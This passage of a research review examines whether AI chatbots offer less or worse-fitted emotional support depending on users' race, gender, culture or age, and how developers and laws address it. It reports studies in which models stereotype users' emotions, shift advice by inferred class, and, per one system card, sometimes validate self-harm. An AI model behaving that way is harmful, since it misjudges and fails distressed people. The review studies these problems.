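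This template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5, compared with 40% of replies by people with a background in psychology. In a second set of posts, it fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but only 6% of Reddit users' comments. In the first set, the order of the tactics from most to least used was nearly the same for the models as for the people (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). These models seem to have learned what supporters most often do but lost much of the variation between supporters, where any bias against particular groups would lie.

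A template limits how far replies to two groups can differ. If a share p of all replies (at least half) contains some tactic, and the groups are equally large, the biggest possible gap between them is

2(1 − p)

Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't compare groups of help-seekers, but their overall rates limit how large a gap between groups could be. GPT-4o validated feelings in 96% of its replies, so its rates for two equally sized groups could differ by at most 8 percentage points. It gave advice in only 55%, so that gap could be as large as 90 points. Replies that follow the same template can also differ in how specific they are.

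The models don't follow the template for every kind of message, either. In the first set, only 1% to 11% of their replies contained a question about the person's situation. But GPT-4o mini must often have asked one in the study by Malik and colleagues, because it asked so many fewer with the Confucian label. The accounts in that study were very short, which left more to ask about. A large gap in exploration is therefore possible when people write briefly, as many do in a chat.

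### Angry men and sad women

A model may also give a poor reply because it has misjudged what the person feels. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, gave five models 7,586 accounts from ISEAR, the collection that Malik and colleagues also used. Each model took the role of a man or a woman and named the main emotion it would feel. The models were Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 in the 2024 audit of Reddit posts. These are some of the totals:

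| Emotion | In the role of a man | In the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

Mistral 7B had the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4. Llama 2 70B had the largest, choosing anger 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B, with the emotions that the writers of the accounts had reported feeling. For accounts of anger, the model was correct 93% of the time when answering as a man and 49% when answering as a woman. Most of its "sadness" answers as a woman were wrong. When answering as a man, it failed to recognize fear in half of the accounts of it.

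If a woman writes that her manager has given her project to a colleague, a model that assumes she is sad might reply, "It's natural to grieve this. Be gentle with yourself tonight." But if she is furious, she may want help deciding how to object. The reply could still score well on EPITOME because it is warm and specific, even though it doesn't offer that help. A frightened man might similarly get advice on controlling his temper. Stereotypes about emotion would therefore lead to replies that misjudge what people need, but not necessarily to colder ones. This explanation is compatible with the slightly warmer replies to female personas that Malik and colleagues found.

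But those researchers also asked newer models to name the emotion in ISEAR accounts, with the user labeled "male" or "female", and the labels hardly changed Llama-3-70B's anger ratings. Telling a model to play a man or a woman encourages caricature, so the older counts probably overstate how often a model misreads a real user because of gender.

Stereotypes about emotion remain strong in some recent models. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had six models fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about a job candidate they had supposedly just hired. The models knew only the candidate's sex. The researchers ran the test in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese and measured how much higher the models scored women than men on emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality.

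When people in 48 countries described themselves, this difference ranged from 0.41 standard deviations in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. Seven of the 24 combinations of model and language exceeded the human maximum, all from Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. The highest was 2.04, for Claude in Korean. Ten fell below the human minimum, all from DeepSeek and two other models built mainly for East Asian users.

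Choi and colleagues caution that the figures for people and models don't measure the same thing. In the human data, a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, while in the model data it measures how much a model's answers vary between repeated runs. A small difference in ratings can therefore produce a large value if the model answers very consistently. The models were also given only a person's sex, whereas a message from someone in distress provides much better evidence of what the person feels.

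### Attention to identity instead of the feeling

Replies to Confucian personas dwelt on culture and asked fewer questions, which suggests that a model can focus on a person's identity at the expense of their feelings. If so, a prominent identity label should affect replies more than a passing cue. This fits the findings that the personas had large effects and that tone barely changed when OpenAI varied the user's stored name, although the tasks also differed.

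Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) produced an extreme version of this effect in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They altered the internal activity of three small models to make them treat the user as a member of a particular group. As they strengthened the change, the answers mentioned the group more and more, until mentions of the group made up the entire answer.

An identity that the user hasn't stated could have this effect only if the model infers it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in Llama 2 13B Chat. Using conversations in which language models played the users, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama's internal activity. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Changing this activity also changed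 Llama's answers. Llama at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers altered its activity to represent the user as lower class, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that saw only the words of these conversations reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The probes may therefore detect only what the wording already reveals, and Garg concludes that their accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user. The flight example shows that this part of the model's activity can affect its advice, but not that the model would have changed its advice on its own.

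Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their probes on sentences in which users introduced themselves, then applying the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The users didn't state their race in these conversations, but in Gemma 2 9B the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of those about stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. When users asked directly about their own demographics, at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

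Before each reading, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which itself prompts the model to guess. The results show that small models can infer a user's identity from their interests, but not that they do so whenever a user describes a bad day.

A model can also represent a trait without using it. In *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), probes of Llama 3.2 3B correctly classified sign-off names as typical of men or women 72% of the time, but such names had no significant effect on GPT-4's replies. The style of the request did have a significant effect. When Van Koevering and Field rewrote 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters to include features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", the replies tended to be plainer and less formal, especially for emails and job applications.

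One proposed explanation is that models use a writing style associated with women, such as hedges and tag questions, as a stand-in for gender. Since the names had no effect, the models seem more likely to have been responding to the style itself. Women who write this way would get different replies in either case. The same could happen in support conversations, where style often carries meaning. Someone who writes "Maybe I'm overreacting, but that was unkind, wasn't it?" is asking for reassurance, and a good reply should take that into account.

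### Training against open bias

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This later training could shrink a gap in empathy between demographic groups, keep it from showing up in obvious tests, or reverse it.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after such training. In an explicit test, the model rated its agreement with statements that linked "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. Agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after the training. In an implicit test, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". It paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before the training and 91.4% after it. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

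Sun and colleagues found that the trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours, and they argue that its safeguards failed because the model didn't recognise race. When they made a smaller version treat the words as racial, its bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model reads the words as colours, much of its bias may concern the colour black rather than Black people. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model chose the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%.

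If later training mainly hides bias, models should treat people more equally when they state their identity than when they only hint at it. OpenAI's study of names fits this prediction, because stating a gender produced fewer harmful stereotypes than giving a name did. The results from the 11 posts that Gabriel and colleagues tested did not show this pattern. GPT-4's average score was 0.015 higher for Black writers than for White writers when race was implied, and 0.025 lower when it was stated. Both differences are well within what chance could produce.

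Later training can also shift a model's outputs in a new direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B, at four stages of its training, to write stories about workers without stating their gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the original model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. Stereotypes about particular jobs persisted.

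The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and associated most of the occupations with men, so simple imitation of them can't explain the shift. Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts, because the original model couldn't follow instructions and had to complete a first-person description instead. This difference doesn't affect the later increases.

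Other studies show that the effect of training depends on the bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that age bias in hiring worsened when OLMo models learned from example answers and hardly changed afterwards. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), instruction training generally raised the expertise scores the models gave but left the ranking of demographic groups mostly unchanged.

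Some finished models now favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring decisions and looked for influences that the models rarely gave as reasons. All the gender and race effects they identified favoured women or Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Overcorrection in later training could explain both this and why many models value Black lives above white ones in forced choices. However, the study didn't compare the models before and after that training.

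Of these studies, only the small test by Gabriel and colleagues scored supportive replies. The research makes it plausible that later training changed the gaps in warmth, but doesn't show whether it widened or narrowed them.

### Errors in the scoring

Some of the gap could come from the scoring. The difference between two groups' average scores is

measured gap = true gap + (average error for group A − average error for group B)

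Suppose half of the replies to each group deserve a 2 for emotional reaction, but a classifier wrongly gives a 1 to one in ten of these replies to group A and two in ten to group B. This creates a gap of 0.05 on emotional reaction, or about 0.017 averaged over the three parts of EPITOME. An error of this size could account for the smallest racial gaps in the 2024 audit (about 0.01), but not the largest (about 0.075).

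Such errors could arise if replies to different groups use different language. A classifier trained on Reddit comments might recognise "I'm so sorry" as warmth but miss comfort phrased in religious terms or in another dialect. A judge model that is given the help-seeker's message might also misidentify the person's feelings. If it labels an angry woman as sad, as Llama 2 13B often did, it could give a lower score to a reply that correctly addressed her anger. This evidence is indirect because the emotion study didn't test judges of empathy.

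If a gap is caused by scoring, it should change when a different model does the scoring, as the age gap did when Yao and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to Claude. The drop in questions to Confucian personas is much harder to explain by scoring, because it was often larger than 0.4 points and human experts agree well about whether a reply explores the person's experience.

### Which causes existing data can separate

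The cause of the Confucian result is the easiest to narrow down. The accounts were identical for every persona, so different troubles can't explain it, and scoring error probably can't either. Attention to identity best explains the missing questions. If this explanation is right, the replies in Malik and colleagues' study with the most cultural language should also contain the fewest questions, which could be checked. The lower warmth could also come partly from low estimates of Asian people's emotion, since Llama 3.1 8B also gave them the lowest estimates in the study by Hou and colleagues.

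Existing data can't show how much of the racial gap in the 2024 audit comes from a reaction to the posters' identity, differences in the posts, or errors in the scoring. Researchers could test for scoring errors fairly cheaply by having people rescore the saved replies without seeing the posters' race.

Researchers could use OLMo 3 to find out whether a gap came from imitation or from later training, which finished models alone can't show. Its developers have released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage, and Star and colleagues have already used the 7B version to write supportive replies. Researchers could give each copy the same messages, changing only the writer's identity, and see at which stage a gap appears. To test the role of emotional stereotypes, they could have each copy name the writer's feeling before it replies, then check whether wrong guesses led to worse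 replies.

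## Attempts to reduce the differences

Anyone who wants to close a gap in empathy first has to decide whether two people who send the same message should get the same reply. If they should, the chatbot's replies must not vary with the person's identity. If the reply should instead fit each person's circumstances, the chatbot needs information about the person and has to use it well. A change that serves one of these aims can work against the other.

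### The same reply, or one that fits

One argument for giving every group identical replies is that a group label reveals very little about a person's problem. A chatbot that learns someone is an immigrant still doesn't know whether they are worried about a visa, the rent or a divorce. In the test by Goel and colleagues, the words "I'm an immigrant" led a model to treat a worry about rent as one about immigration status. A chatbot that ignored the label would have avoided that mistake. Identical treatment is also easy to check, because any consistent difference between the replies counts as a failure.

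A reply that helps one person can be useless to another, as a US crisis line is to someone in Mexico. The scoring rules of EMPATH, Chacón Sartori's test of support chatbots, therefore call for local services, such as Línea de la Vida in Mexico and the 988 line in the United States. They also list phrases that may signal a crisis in each country, such as "Quiero desaparecer" ("I want to disappear"). The effect of wording may also depend on age. In the randomised trial by Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, simpler and more casual wording raised teenagers' ratings by about 0.4 points but made no significant difference to adults' ratings.

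In both examples the chatbot adapts to something that directly affects the help, rather than guessing what a person feels from their race or religion. It can often find out what matters by asking. "What do you think your mum will say?" is a good question for a nursing student in Seoul or in Dublin, and the answer is more useful than the student's nationality. The drop in questions to Confucian personas is therefore worrying even for someone who favours adaptation, because remarking on filial piety instead of asking a question adapts the reply to the group without finding out anything about the person.

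The two aims need different measurements. A counterfactual test of expressed empathy suits identical replies. For adapted replies, researchers should compare how often each group gets what it needs:

P(need met | A = 0) = P(need met | A = 1)

Someone in crisis needs a phone line they can call, so replies that give two people different numbers can both succeed. Most other needs are harder to define in advance. Researchers would also have to count unwanted adaptation, such as replies that attribute someone's distress to their identity when nothing in the message does.

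### Telling GPT-4 to ignore race or to consider it

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it needs no retraining. In their audit of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Gabriel and colleagues tried two prompts that called for replies in the style of a mental-health forum. In MHF-2 they asked GPT-4 to respond without using the writer's race, gender or age ("unaware"), and in MHF-3 they asked it to use them ("aware"). The paper's main text only paraphrases these two prompts. The one it quotes is the social-media prompt, which asks GPT-4 to help "in the style of a social media post" and not to say that it can't provide the help.

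The May 2024 preprint describes MHF-2 inconsistently. Its mitigation section groups MHF-2 with MHF-3, as if both told the model to use demographic attributes. The earlier description is probably correct, because the two settings produced sharply different results. Replies to Black posters still scored significantly lower with MHF-2, while MHF-3 was the only setting in which GPT-4 had no significant racial gap.

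In the preprint, Gabriel and colleagues report the same success for Mental-LLaMA but not for GPT-3.5. They are more cautious in the final version, where they report mixed results for both models. So the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from one old version of GPT-4.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, citing research in which explicit mentions of race counteracted implicit bias, though they note that being explicit doesn't always work. This also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model's safeguards can fail when it doesn't detect that race is involved. An instruction to consider race might trigger those safeguards, but nobody has tested whether this happened in GPT-4.

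The gap may also have remained but been too small to detect. With only 47 posts from writers labelled White, a gap in emotional reaction probably had to reach about 0.19 points to be statistically significant. If the gap were 0.20 with the ordinary forum instruction and 0.15 with MHF-3, only the first would be significant (p ≈ 0.04, compared with p ≈ 0.12), even though MHF-3 had removed just a quarter of the gap. The 95% interval for the second gap would run from about −0.04 to 0.34, which includes both no gap and one larger than the original.

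To show that a gap has gone, researchers have to choose a margin beforehand, say 0.05 points, and find that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. Young and Matthews did this with pain ratings. If emotional-reaction scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, meeting that margin would take about 1,100 posts per group, even if the measured gap were exactly zero. A check that needs fewer posts would be to compare the replies each post got under the two instructions, then test whether MHF-3 raised scores more for replies to Black posters than for replies to White posters. Each post's subject is the same under both instructions, so it would add much less noise.

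Gabriel and colleagues' conclusion that demographic-aware prompting can mitigate bias is too strong as general advice. An instruction that seems to help Black posters with one model could encourage stereotypes about other users in another model. Malik and colleagues also told models to take the user's identity into account, and they found the largest gaps in this literature. They didn't run the same personas without that instruction, so it may not have caused the gaps.

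### Training a model to disregard the profile

Fang and colleagues tried to change the model itself. They wanted it to learn that a stored user profile shouldn't affect an answer to which it is irrelevant. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

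Here c is the chosen answer, r is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. σ converts the number in brackets into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. The quantity falls as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly than it did at the start.

Fang and colleagues began with 5,000 questions from Tülu 3, a public set of training data, and attached a random user profile to each. They generated five answers per question, three of them with an instruction to check the profile and acknowledge that it was irrelevant. A judge model then assessed the answers. Preferred answers had to be correct, show no influence from the profile and state that it was irrelevant. Rejected answers had to be wrong, and were balanced between those the profile had influenced and those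 it hadn't. Another filter kept about 20% of the pairs, and the training used 500 examples.

The appendix gives a different account of the process, in which Fang and colleagues started with 1,000 questions, none about emotions, and used GPT-OSS 20B to write the answers. They chose this fairly small model because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 usually answered correctly despite an irrelevant profile, which left too few wrong answers to reject. Strong models from 2025 were therefore already hard to distract with irrelevant profiles on general questions.

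They trained two very small models. Gaps on the emotional-understanding test are in percentage points, and a positive one favours advantaged profiles.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B, before → after | Qwen-3-1.7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between profiles | 5.50 → −2.30 | 1.70 → 0.40 |
| Emotional understanding (%) | 53.3 → 63.7 | 59.1 → 60.3 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | 55.7 → 62.4 | 59.6 → 66.4 |
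| Following instructions (%) | 59.5 → 55.4 | 60.9 → 58.8 |

After training, Gemma did slightly better with disadvantaged profiles, reversing a larger gap in favour of advantaged ones. If the test had 33 questions, as in the main experiment, the gap went from about 1.8 questions to 0.8 in the opposite direction. Qwen's gap was only about half a question before training. Fang and colleagues give no margins of error for these changes and call the results preliminary.

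The models may have learned to answer more accurately rather than to ignore profiles, because every rejected answer was wrong. The gain of almost 7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fits that explanation. Fang and colleagues also left out repetitive answers and failures to answer, which could have affected scores differently before and after training. Training another copy on right and wrong answers without profiles would show how much of the improvement depended on the profiles.

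Both models also became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points. In a support conversation, that might mean that the chatbot tells someone to see a therapist after they have asked it not to.

This training also suits a question about a stranger's promotion better than a message from someone in distress. If the nursing student works nights and has a small child, advice about revision should account for both. A model trained to ignore her profile would give worse advice, and it would sound cold if it told her that her background was irrelevant. Training data for support would need some examples in which the profile should change the answer and others in which it shouldn't. It would also need actual replies, because the test here was multiple choice.

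### Leaving the memory out

A developer could withhold the user's stored profile when a conversation turns to feelings, so that the profile can't affect the model's response. Ten of the 15 models that Fang and colleagues tested did better on the main test without a profile. This is only indirect evidence for the approach, because the questions were about other people, not the user's own troubles.

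Selecting only the relevant facts from the profile shrank the gap much more in Llama 4 Maverick than in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Mistral Large 2, the gap was 1.5 points with the whole profile and 1.8 with the selected sentences, and neither gap was statistically significant. The software always retrieved three sentences, even when nothing in the profile was relevant to the question, so a system that could retrieve none might do better.

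Withholding memory from an assistant might force a user who told it about a miscarriage last month to explain it all again. But an assistant that remembers can mention the miscarriage while she is planning a friend's baby shower. EMPATH measures this second failure, which Chacón Sartori calls sensitive-context reintroduction. Withholding memory also does not remove clues to identity in the message itself, such as dialect.

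Users could decide which facts an assistant may use in such conversations, but Fang and colleagues didn't test this. The nearest evidence is from OpenAI, which found a lower rate of gender stereotypes when names were in Custom Instructions than when they were in memory. The note attached to those instructions may explain the difference better than the user's control does. Controls also depend on people noticing a problem, which is hard when they see only the replies they receive.

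Fang and colleagues recommend that developers test memory before adding it to a product, to see whether it creates a gap between groups on questions where the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google measure

Anthropic trains its models to respond to distress with empathy and care, and publishes tests of how they handle it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, gives these results for Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm:

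| Measure | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single messages that may indicate risk | 99.30% | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless single messages | 0% | 0.45% |
| Conversations with appropriate behaviour throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

A "harmless" reply is one that doesn't facilitate harm, so it could still be cold. The test of whole conversations comes closer to measuring the quality of support. Another Claude model plays the user according to a written persona, and a grader applies a rubric designed for the type of risk. Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that the model being tested sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the system prompt on claude.ai to reduce the validation of self-harm.

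None of the mental-health results compare users by race, gender or age. The single-message figures combine seven languages, so if support were worse in Hindi than in English, the average might not show it. Splitting the existing conversations by group wouldn't help much. If half of the simulated users had been Black and half white, the difference between the two groups would be uncertain by about 28 points in the test without a system prompt.

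Anthropic tests demographic bias separately, with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer multiple-choice questions about people. It doesn't test how the model supports people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, but this comparison is again of overall performance.

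Identical treatment can serve some users poorly, as one detail of the September tests shows. The claude.ai instructions direct people with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. That referral would be of little use to a user in Seoul, but if she received it, a counterfactual test of nationality would find no difference.

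OpenAI also tests replies about mental health separately from differences between groups. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports safety tests of the October 2025 update, including one set for mental health and another for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI scores both mainly on whether a reply breaks its policies, so a curt reply could pass. OpenAI's test of user names compares groups but doesn't measure warmth towards people in distress.

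KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Gemini will direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. This could help people from every group, but the benefit depends on whether Gemini recognises a crisis equally well however people express it.

Outside evaluators also tend to test mental-health responses and bias separately. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment of Google's AI search features, used 652 prompts to test responses on 13 mental-health topics, including psychosis and self-harm. It tested bias in a different section, with standard benchmarks such as the one Anthropic uses.

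Developers could combine these tests with little new work. Anthropic could change only a simulated user's age or race and score the replies for warmth as well as safety. OpenAI could add messages from people in distress to its test of names. Either test would need many repeated conversations to distinguish a small gap from ordinary variation.

### Benchmarks and legal requirements

EMPATH comes closer to what such a test would need. Its 34 simulated users include older adults, Indigenous people, people in rural areas, deported people and users with disabilities, and one of its five dimensions is cultural adaptation. In one scenario, a 35-year-old woman insists that she is only tired, but mentions that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled her therapy. The scoring rules check whether the chatbot responds to these warning signs despite her denial.

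A stricter version of the rules replaces the overall score with five yes-or-no checks, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about safety. These checks suit replies adapted to the user, because two replies can pass with different wording. The main study included varied users, but it can't isolate differences between groups. Each model had only one conversation per measure, so the user's identity and the problem changed together.

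Illinois and California passed laws in 2025 on AI therapy and companion chatbots, respectively, but as passed, neither law requires companies to compare the quality of support across demographic groups. The Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, though people can still confide in a general chatbot. The California law requires operators to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and to tell users they are talking to a machine where they could be misled. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers a separate California law on the most capable AI models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That framework deals with systemic risks, and a small difference in warmth is unlikely to count as one.

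*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends requiring companies that develop general-purpose models or build products with them to gather and share information relevant to fairness. This avoids writing a single definition of equal treatment into law, which would be difficult for emotional support because giving everyone identical replies can conflict with giving everyone equally helpful ones. Under such a rule, a support service might have to disclose which stored facts influence its replies and publish results for each group, with margins of error. It could report both the gap in expressed empathy for identical messages and how often people in each group got help they could use.
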